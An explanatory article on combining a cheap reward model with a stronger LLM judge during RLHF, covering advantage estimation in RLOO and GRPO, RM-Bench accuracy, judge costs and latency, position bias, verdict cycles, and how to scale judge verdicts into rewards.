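# Adding a stronger model's judgments to a reward model in RLHF: what a limited number of calls buys

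## What does a reward model do in RLHF, and why add a stronger judge?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Even a modest training run produces tens of thousands of responses, far more than people can grade as they appear. Developers therefore collect a fixed set of human comparisons, fit a small model to them, and use that model to grade the responses. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score in one forward pass. It is fast but often wrong on text unlike its training data. A stronger language model, prompted to act as a judge, makes fewer mistakes but costs much more to run. Some teams now use both in the same training run, with the judge supplying only some of the scores.

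*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual three-stage pipeline to a 2020 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on prompts paired with good responses, typically written by people. Second, they train the reward model on human comparisons of responses. Third, they train the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers can add a stronger judge at this last stage.

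### One training step

The reinforcement learning stage repeats a loop that *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) divides into rollout, reward evaluation and policy training. The policy receives a batch of prompts and writes several responses to each, sampling at random so that they differ. Each sampled response is a rollout. The reward model scores every rollout, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages. A rollout's advantage measures how much better it scored than the other rollouts for the same prompt. The conversion is needed because some prompts attract high scores whatever the policy writes, so a raw score of 3 gives no hint whether to encourage a response or discourage it. Finally the algorithm changes the policy's weights to reduce the loss

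$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are its rollouts, $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to it. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, those with a negative one less likely. The next batch of rollouts then comes from a slightly different policy.

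Left to itself, this loop would chase the reward model's score wherever it led. The full objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, training subtracts $\beta \log (\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from each rollout's reward. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because the policy's text loses coherence without it. But according to the textbook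 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many pipelines now switch the penalty off when training reasoning models, where a program can often check the answer.

### From comparisons to scores

Human raters seldom supply the numbers that a reward model has to produce. Consistent numerical ratings take more labour and a precise rubric, so most datasets record only which of two responses a rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality $r^*$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends on the gap:

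$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any gap into a probability. Equal quality gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training the reward model $r$ means choosing the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, which comes to minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)$$

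averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 2 adds about 0.13 to the loss. The same margin in the wrong direction adds about 2.13, so the pairs it gets wrong dominate the training.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a given prompt would leave the fit unchanged. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that human comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward model's scores, even with unlimited data.

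A preference model avoids this ambiguity. It takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs a single number $p(x,y_1,y_2)$, an estimate of how much better the first response is than the second. Its loss is the same as before, with $p(x,y_w,y_l)$ in place of the difference of scores. Since the order of the two responses can sway the output, Xu and colleagues train on every pair in both orders, flipping the label when they swap the responses. A preference model can also represent cycles, where raters as a group favour A over B, B over C and C over A. A reward model can't, because it gives each response one score. However, a preference model doesn't score responses individually, and reinforcement learning seems to need a score for each rollout.

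### Why verdicts on pairs are enough

For a common class of algorithms it does not. The simplest is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues and applied to RLHF. Each rollout's baseline is the average reward of its siblings:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (r_i - r_j).$$

The second equality holds because $r_i$ is the average of $K-1$ copies of itself, so it can move inside the sum. If four rollouts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the siblings of the best one average 0, so its advantage is 2. Averaging its differences from the siblings gives the same result, $(1+2+3)/3 = 2$. The other three advantages are 2/3, −2/3 and −2. Adding ten to every score would not change these advantages, so the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in the scores does not affect them.

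Xu and colleagues build their method on this identity. Since the advantage needs only differences within a group, those differences can come from any source that estimates them, including a preference model or a judge's verdict that one rollout beats another, provided the verdict is converted to a number. The source can also vary from pair to pair. Four rollouts form six pairs, for example, and a preference model could label five while a judge labels the sixth. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a close relative of RLOO, also depends only on differences within the group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result.

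Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, instead trains a separate network, the critic, to predict the reward, and may keep four models in memory at once. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat PPO across their datasets and base models, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the lack of a critic among RLOO's advantages. Group-based methods were therefore already attractive before anyone wanted to add a judge to them.

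### Where reward models go wrong

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons between responses. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on a public dataset of about 7,000 preference pairs, which cannot cover everything a policy might write. Good responses in such data also tend to share surface features like length and tidy formatting, and a model can reduce its loss by learning those features instead of the substance.

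*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this failure. One example compares three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation that names quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a third version, which kept the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. Even small gaps like these matter, because training uses the differences between scores. If these had been three rollouts in one RLOO group, the correct answer would have had an advantage of −0.085 and the padded wrong one +0.185, so the update would have trained the policy to favour padded, incorrect answers.

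The benchmark does the same with 1,327 prompts in chat, math, code and safety. For most prompts, the same model wrote both the right and the wrong response, so knowing which model wrote a response barely helps identify the right one. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of the right response with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the hard ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

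The top reward model in Liu and colleagues' ranking was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, released in September 2024. Xu and colleagues later used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from early 2025, as a judge on the same test, without any special training for judging.

| RM-Bench accuracy (%) | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| Normal | 74.7 | 91.3 |
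| Hard | 46.6 | 78.9 |
| Chat | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| Math | 60.6 | 95.7 |
| Code | 54.5 | 87.8 |
| Safety | 95.7 | 92.0 |

The reward model did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. Its accuracy fell to 28.4% on the hard math subset and 30.7% on the hard code subset, which means it preferred the wrong answer because of style about seven times in ten. The judge was 32 points better on the hard subset but only 5 points better on the easy one, and it was slightly worse on safety. Because its advantage varies so much, it could make sense to call a judge selectively. Both models are old, and newer reward models score well above Skywork's 2024 release.

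How much a benchmark gap matters for training is less certain. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between reward models' RM-Bench accuracy and the performance of policies trained on them. That is suggestive, and higher than the 0.21 they cite for the older RewardBench, but the experiment covered only four reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trained policies against successive checkpoints of one small judge, suggests that the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a fixed test may not be the best source of reward during training.

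### What a judge does differently

Using a language model as a judge became standard after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. A judge can grade one response on a scale or compare two. Zheng and colleagues noted that single grades may miss subtle differences and tend to fluctuate more than comparisons. Xu and colleagues use comparisons, one per judge call. Their prompt lists six criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and asks for one of three labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or the judge really cannot tell.

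A reward model outputs only a single number, whereas a judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, for example by redoing a calculation or tracing a piece of code. In tests by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to math questions in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it solved correctly when asked separately. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

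Later experiments separate the effect of reasoning from that of model size. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning mode on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy from 60% to 79% on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons and from 77% to 96% on its reasoning tasks. On safety, reasoning added less than 4 points, and a written rubric without reasoning did better. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one 8-billion-parameter model to judge with and without reasoning. It scored 80.3% on RM-Bench when it had to answer with its first token and 88.2% when it reasoned first.

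Reasoning does not help on every task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison, with reasoning on and off, across three benchmarks and found the largest gains in math and coding, where judging means checking steps. On factual questions the two modes usually agreed, and reasoning sometimes introduced irrelevant considerations that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The judge's size also matters. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), ordinary reward models beat judge-style ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while the judge-style models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. A judge worth calling is therefore likely to be large, or at least trained for the task.

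Judges have weaknesses too. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time. One remedy is to ask once in each order, which doubles the number of calls.

### How AI feedback entered RLHF

AI feedback was first used in place of human labels and was collected before reinforcement learning began. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model write two responses to a harmful prompt and asked a model which one better followed a written principle. They combined these AI comparisons of harmlessness with human comparisons of helpfulness and trained a scorer on both. They call the scorer a preference model, but it scores one response at a time, so it is a reward model in Xu and colleagues' terms. In statistical terms, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human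 Feedback* (2026), the method replaces the probability that a human prefers a response with the probability that an AI does, and any bias in the AI's preferences carries over into training.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human feedback directly, using Google's PaLM 2 models. For summaries, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to a supervised fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

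Lee and colleagues also pointed out that a reward model trained on labels collected beforehand goes "stale" as training changes the policy. It learned from the initial policy's responses, and the new rollouts look less and less like them. Their alternative, direct-RLAIF, drops the reward model and has a language model grade every rollout from 1 to 10 during training. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size. But to limit computation, the researchers used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the live judge. In their test of labelling summaries, that size agreed with humans 62.7% of the time and the largest 78.0%.

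A reward model trained on a strong judge's labels before RLHF begins becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because it errs most on text far from its training data, and the policy tends to move toward such text. A judge used on every rollout may have to be a weak one to stay within budget. Xu and colleagues try a compromise in which the inexpensive reward model scores everything and a strong judge also evaluates some of the comparisons during training. The judge makes fewer errors on unfamiliar text, but the number of calls is limited, and each call compares only one pair of responses.

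## What would it cost to have the judge score everything?

The cost depends first on whether the judge scores responses one at a time or compares them in pairs. Suppose a run has $N$ prompts and the policy writes $K$ rollouts for each. Scoring every rollout separately takes $NK$ calls. Comparing every pair takes

$$N \cdot \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

calls, since each of the $K$ rollouts has $K-1$ possible partners and counting them all includes every pair twice. With four rollouts per prompt, that means four calls for separate scores and six for comparisons. With eight rollouts it means eight and 28. Doubling the group from four to eight therefore doubles the number of separate scores but multiplies the number of comparisons by almost five. Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the comparisons again.

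Xu and colleagues trained their policy on 19,456 prompts with four rollouts each, which makes 116,736 pairs. Their judge, DeepSeek-R1, ran on a remote service that accepted 200 requests a minute, so judging every pair once would have taken 9.7 hours. At their heaviest use of the judge during training, they made 21,363 calls, which covers about 18% of the pairs and takes 1.8 hours. At their lightest use of uncertainty-based routing, they made 7,668 calls, which takes 38 minutes. The run was small, a single pass over a third of a public prompt dataset. Using the full dataset would triple these figures. Even on the smaller set, judging every pair would take 45 hours with eight rollouts per prompt instead of four.

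### The price in dollars

Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, with one price for the input a model reads and a higher one for the output it writes. For $C$ calls the bill is

$$C\left(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}\right),$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens per call and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token.

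The token counts have to be assumed. I assume 300 tokens for the judge's instructions, 200 for the prompt and 500 for each response, which is about half the maximum length that Xu and colleagues allowed. A comparison of two responses then has 1,500 input tokens, and a separate score for one response has 1,000. I also assume 1,000 output tokens, including the judge's reasoning. This is close to an average of 982 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where small reasoning models supplied the rewards for entire training runs.

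At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model, at \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at \$1.32 and \$3.96 during peak hours. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. At these prices, one comparison costs 5.2 cents with Fable and 0.6 cents with V4 Pro.

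| 19,456 prompts | Calls | Hours at 200 calls a minute | Fable 5.2 (US dollars) | V4 Pro, peak (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rollouts, separate scores | 77,824 | 6.5 | 3,736 | 411 |
| 4 rollouts, all pairs | 116,736 | 9.7 | 6,070 | 693 |
| 4 rollouts, 18% of pairs | 21,363 | 1.8 | 1,111 | 127 |
| 8 rollouts, separate scores | 155,648 | 13.0 | 7,471 | 822 |
| 8 rollouts, all pairs | 544,768 | 45.4 | 28,328 | 3,236 |

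Fable is not unusually expensive for a frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of \$10 and \$50, at which the 116,736 comparisons would cost about \$7,600. Any of these sums is small for a large laboratory, but even the costs in the V4 Pro column become substantial for a university group that repeats the run with several settings and random seeds.

Output length affects the cost most, because the judge's reasoning makes up 77% of the price of a Fable comparison and two thirds of a V4 Pro one. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning written at low, medium and high effort, and the versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per response. With outputs of those lengths, judging every pair with Fable would cost about \$1,600, \$2,300 and \$6,000, though the low-effort judge agreed less with the experiment's gold judge. A frontier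 model that reasons for 5,000 tokens per comparison would raise the bill to almost \$25,000. A team can estimate its own cost by running a few hundred comparisons before training and checking the token counts on the bill. It should run them on the model it plans to use, because Anthropic says its recent models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones.

Prices also change, in both directions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at \$10 and \$50, so the newer model costs a fifth less. In August 2026, DeepSeek announced that V4 Pro's peak output price would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, as 吕 (2026) reported in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fable still costs almost nine times as much per comparison as V4 Pro.

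### Measured time and hardware

Xu and colleagues timed their system on the 11,943 comparisons of RM-Bench. Their preference model alone took 518 seconds on four A100 GPUs. Sending every pair to DeepSeek-R1 as well took 5,642 seconds, almost eleven times as long. If the preference model took the first 518 seconds, the judge handled about 140 comparisons a minute, below the service's limit of 200. At that rate, judging every pair in their training run would have taken about 14 hours, compared with 9.7 hours at the limit.

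Some pairs also take longer to judge than others. When the researchers sent the judge the 44% of RM-Bench pairs that their preference model was least sure of, judging took 19% longer than for the same number of randomly chosen pairs. On RewardBench, where they sent 24% of the pairs, it took 70% longer. They conclude that the uncertain pairs are harder. A budget based on the average pair will therefore be too low if the judge receives mostly difficult ones. Zhang and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a system that learns when to use reasoning on one dataset can exceed its budget on another, where the costs differ.

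These timings leave out the judge's hardware, which someone else hosted. The training run used eight A100s: two for the preference model, four for the policy and its reference copy, and two for generating rollouts. Liu and colleagues hosted their own judges, so their figures include the judges' hardware. They trained each policy on four machines with eight A100s each and ran the reasoning judge on another four such machines. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging, even though the judges had at most 8 billion parameters. Even a small reasoning judge needs a lot of compute because it writes its analysis token by token for every rollout, much as the policy writes the rollout itself.

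A small judge also has to be trained before it can save any compute. Based on the times Liu and colleagues report, preparing one reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours. That is less than the 3,840 GPU-hours that judging takes in a single policy run, and the same judge can be used in several runs.

The estimates above are for judges that score one response at a time. When Liu and colleagues tried a judge that compares pairs, training took about six times as long on the same hardware, so they ran no larger experiments with it. At that rate, a 120-hour run would take a month. They used eight rollouts per prompt, for which the formulas give 3.5 times as many calls as scoring each response separately, or seven times as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The judge also has to read two responses per call instead of one.

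### Money, latency and idle GPUs

With an expensive judge, the team pays for tokens or for the judge's GPUs, and the training run takes longer. The GPUs that train the policy may also sit idle, because the algorithm cannot compute a group's advantages until the group's last verdict arrives.

Each batch in Xu and colleagues' run had 256 prompts and therefore 1,536 pairs. Judging all of them at 200 a minute takes 7.7 minutes, and the run had 76 batches. If all eight training GPUs sat idle during judging, the run would waste 78 GPU-hours, worth \$156 at an assumed rent of \$2 per GPU-hour. That is little next to a Fable bill of \$6,070, but waiting makes up a larger share of the cost when the judge is cheaper or the training cluster is larger. With 32 GPUs, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the same wait would cost about \$620, nearly as much as the V4 Pro calls.

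Batch processing is cheaper but slower. Anthropic and several other providers halve their prices for requests that can wait. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists three prices for the same open-weight model, depending on speed: \$3.96 per million output tokens for an immediate answer, \$2.97 for a delayed one, and \$1.98 for one within 24 hours. The 24-hour option works very well for labelling a fixed set of comparisons before training, but it is close to useless during training, because each update needs verdicts on rollouts from the latest policy. If each of the 76 batches took the full 24 hours, the run would last about eleven weeks.

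DeepSeek charges half price outside its peak hours, with no extra wait for verdicts. The peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. A ten-hour run that starts at 10:00 UTC avoids them, so judging every pair would cost about \$350 instead of \$693.

Fable's fast mode generates output up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, which shortens the wait for each verdict but doesn't help if the limit is on requests per minute. DeepSeek instead limits how many requests a customer can have open at once, to 500 for V4 Pro. If each verdict took a minute, that would allow 500 a minute, and the 116,736 comparisons would take a little under four hours. Xu and colleagues attribute their limit of 200 a minute to their budget and the early date of the experiments, so the 9.7 hours reflect the service they used more than judges in general.

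With prompt caching, a provider stores its processed form of the opening text that requests share and charges less to reuse it. For Fable, the price drops from \$8 to \$0.20 per million tokens. The judge prompt of Xu and colleagues begins with the instructions, followed by the user's prompt and then the two responses. All calls share the instructions, and the six comparisons for one prompt also share that prompt. Together, the instructions and the prompt make up 500 of the assumed 1,500 input tokens. If the provider caches text that short, and ignoring the surcharge for storing it, caching saves at most 7.5% of the cost of a Fable comparison and 11% of a V4 Pro one. It cannot reduce the cost of the reasoning, and it does little to reduce latency here because the judge spends most of its time writing.

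Asynchronous training reduces GPU idle time. The simplest step, which Xu and colleagues took, is to send requests without waiting for earlier ones to return. A fully asynchronous system also lets the policy generate the next batch of rollouts while the judge scores the previous one. Some rollouts then come from a slightly outdated policy, but GRPO can tolerate a short lag. Its objective uses the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and limits how much that ratio can affect the update.

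Asynchronous training doesn't change the cost of tokens, and it saves time only by letting the judge run alongside other work. Suppose that generating rollouts and updating the policy take two minutes per batch. If the judge needs 7.7 minutes to score all 1,536 pairs, the training GPUs are still idle for most of each cycle. With only 276 pairs, the largest number per batch in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the judge finishes in about 83 seconds, and the GPUs can avoid waiting for it.

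### Terms of use

A team that can afford a frontier judge may still lack permission to train on its verdicts. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products, except under a "Permitted Exception". Its *Business Terms* describe an exception for models meant mainly to categorize, classify or organize data, provided the customer does not distribute them. A private reward model trained on a judge's verdicts might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot trained on them would fit that description much less easily. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, bar customers from using Anthropic's services to train competing AI models without the company's approval.

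Open-weight judges avoid these clauses, which may be one reason so many published experiments use them. Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as their gold judge partly because they could read its reasoning, which they needed to train the smaller judges. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment after a provider has withdrawn or updated its models. Open weights can still come with conditions. According to 吕, the licence of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, requires companies that sell access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes \$20 million over twelve months. A laboratory that runs the model only to judge its own rollouts does not sell such access.

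## How does a judge's verdict become a training signal?

The judge returns a label, but RLOO and GRPO need numeric rewards. A training program can convert the label to a number and either use it in place of the preference model's score or average the two. It can also use the judged cases to estimate and correct the preference model's errors.

### Replacing the preference model's output

Xu and colleagues send a pair to the judge when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. They then discard the preference model's output for that pair and use

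$$J(x,y_i,y_j)=\begin{cases}\sigma^{-1}(1-\epsilon) & \text{if } y_i \text{ wins}\\ 0 & \text{if they tie}\\ \sigma^{-1}(\epsilon) & \text{if } y_i \text{ loses}\end{cases}\qquad \sigma^{-1}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The inverse sigmoid $\sigma^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a difference in quality, in the units of the Bradley–Terry model. The small number $\epsilon$ is the probability that the verdict is wrong. A tie corresponds to a probability of one half, which gives a difference of zero.

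Suppose the preference model's outputs for four rollouts match scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, so response 1 scores 0.4 higher than response 2. The judge compares only these two and prefers response 2. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the difference changes from 0.4 to −4.6. Each advantage is an average of three differences, so response 1's advantage falls by 1.67 and response 2's rises by the same amount.

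| Advantage | Preference model only | Verdict worth 4.6 | Verdict worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.80 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| Response 2 | 0.27 | 1.93 | 1.07 |
| Response 3 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Response 4 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

All six labels are consistent with the ranking 2, 1, 3, 4. Yet when the verdict is worth 4.6, response 1 gets the lowest advantage, because the one hard verdict against it outweighs the two softer scores in its favor. It ends up below response 4, even though the preference model placed it 1.2 ahead of response 4 and the judge never compared the two.

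In their training runs, Xu and colleagues used a milder setting, converting verdicts to −2, 0 and +2, which corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of about 0.12. The same reversal then shifts the two advantages by 0.80, and the advantages keep the ranking that the labels imply.

A sensible value for $\epsilon$ is the judge's actual error rate. A win worth 2 suits a judge that is right 88% of the time, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's overall score of 88.1% on RM-Bench. But DeepSeek-R1 is right on only 78.9% of the hard comparisons, where a win should be worth 1.3, and on 95.7% of the math comparisons, where it should be worth 3.1. Any single constant therefore gives too much weight to some verdicts and too little to others. Setting $\epsilon = 0.01$ assumes the judge is right 99% of the time.

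A program can also cap the differences, which has the same effect on verdicts as raising $\epsilon$. The clipping built into PPO and GRPO can't replace this cap, because it limits the change in token probabilities and has no effect on the first update after sampling. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does keep every advantage at or below $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) when there are four rollouts, but it also shrinks the other advantages in the group. In the example with a verdict worth 4.6, response 2 gets an advantage of 1.70, while response 4's advantage goes from −1.34 to −0.70 even though no verdict concerned it.

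Making verdicts too weak can also hurt training. An $\epsilon$ close to one half would make judge calls nearly useless. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the variance of the rewards strongly correlated with how fast the policy raised its reward. A more accurate reward model could produce a worse policy within a fixed amount of training if its scores varied too little.

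### When the order of the responses changes the verdict

Many newer judges share GPT-4's sensitivity to the order of the responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 44% and Llama3-8B on 76%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which has judges compare chatbot answers that contain advertising, found that eight judges changed an average of 31% of their verdicts, and the most consistent one changed 24%.

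Judges also differ in the direction and strength of their position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's verdict changed with the order of the summaries on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on one. A team should therefore test its own judge on a few hundred pairs, shown in both orders, before training.

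A team that asks in both orders can combine the answers:

$$\bar J(y_i,y_j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(y_i,y_j)-J(y_j,y_i)\right].$$

If a win counts as ±2 and a tie as 0, averaging the verdicts from the two presentation orders gives ±2 when the same response wins both times, 0 when each response wins once, and ±1 when one verdict is a win and the other a tie. Xu and colleagues average over both orders for their preference model, whose forward passes take little compute. Their call counts imply that the judge saw each pair in only one order.

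Judging each pair in only one order saves half the calls and does less damage than the figures above suggest. The rollouts for a prompt come in arbitrary order, so position bias doesn't favor any particular kind of response. It adds noise to training instead of pushing the policy in a consistent direction. With a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a second call on the same pair would probably help less than a first call on another pair. With a judge like Haiku, a single verdict on a close pair may be little more informative than a coin toss.

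Some order effects remain even when the judge scores each response separately. When *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the items in the judge's rubric, the top-ranked response changed in 21% to 38% of cases even for gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge tested. Shuffling the rubric items at random requires no extra calls and, according to the paper, is enough if the only goal is better correlation with human ratings.

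### Verdicts that form a cycle

A judge's verdicts can form cycles, just as the preferences of a group of raters can. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts such cycles as one form of inconsistency. Another occurs when a judge calls responses A and B tied, and B and C tied, but not A and C.

Cycles waste calls but do not break the algorithm. With three rollouts and wins worth 2, each response in a cycle has one difference of +2 and one of −2, so every advantage is zero and the three calls give no information about how the responses compare. The same happens when each rollout's reward is the share of its siblings that it beat, as Liu and colleagues set it with their pairwise judge, because in a cycle of three that share is one half for all three. This win rate amounts to the Borda count, an old voting rule that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) lists among the classical ways to turn pairwise comparisons into a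 ranking.

Combining a judge with a preference model can create cycles that neither has on its own. Suppose the judge ranks A above B and B above C, while the preference model ranks C above A by 0.3. The advantages of A, B and C are 0.85, 0 and −0.85, which match the judge's order because its verdicts are larger than the preference model's margin.

Cycles are probably more common in training than in most published tests. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts generally became less consistent as the models being compared got closer in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout. In RLHF, all the rollouts come from the same policy, so they are probably close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that inconsistent verdicts often fall on the comparisons that matter least for recovering a ranking.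 That is less reassuring here, because the replacement rule counts a win in a near tie as much as a clear win.

### Averaging, and why the scales must match

A program can keep the reward model's score $r$ and combine it with the judge's grade $J$ as $(1-w)\,r + w\,J$, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. However, the two may be on very different scales. If the reward model's scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the judge's grades have one of 1.5, equal weights give the judge five times the influence.

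The judge's grades and the reward model's scores can also have different zero points. Suppose a judge grades one rollout 7 out of 9, while the reward model gives the other three rollouts in the group about −3. Combining these scores gives the first rollout an advantage of 10, regardless of its quality. A team that uses separate grades must therefore have the judge grade the whole group or first map its grades onto the reward model's scale. Using differences between pairs removes the zero-point mismatch but not the mismatch in spread.

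One solution is to standardize each source within the group before combining them. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) normalizes the two sources separately when training with GRPO, because adding the raw rewards first and normalizing the sum gives a different result. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that GDPO's developers also adopted separate normalization, after finding that the learning signal in GRPO collapses when there are several rewards. But standardizing stretches small differences, so four nearly identical rollouts end up as far apart as four very different ones. Log-odds, the units of the replacement rule, are an alternative when both sources can supply a probability that one response beats the other.

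Many judges can supply more than a label. Before it writes a grade, a language model assigns a probability to every possible grade, and the expected score is their weighted average:

$$s=\sum_k k\,p(k).$$

Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. Liu and colleagues used expected scores as rewards because they preserve this difference.

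Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of a judge's distribution over answers beat its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded responses from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, its most likely grades were tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. Using the mean instead gave 72% accuracy on those pairs.

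Ties weaken the training signal in group-based training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight rollouts with rewards of 0.8 six times, 0.6 and 0, where 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. GRPO would strongly discourage the response that scored 0 and treat the six best ones alike. If all eight had the same reward, the group would provide no training signal.

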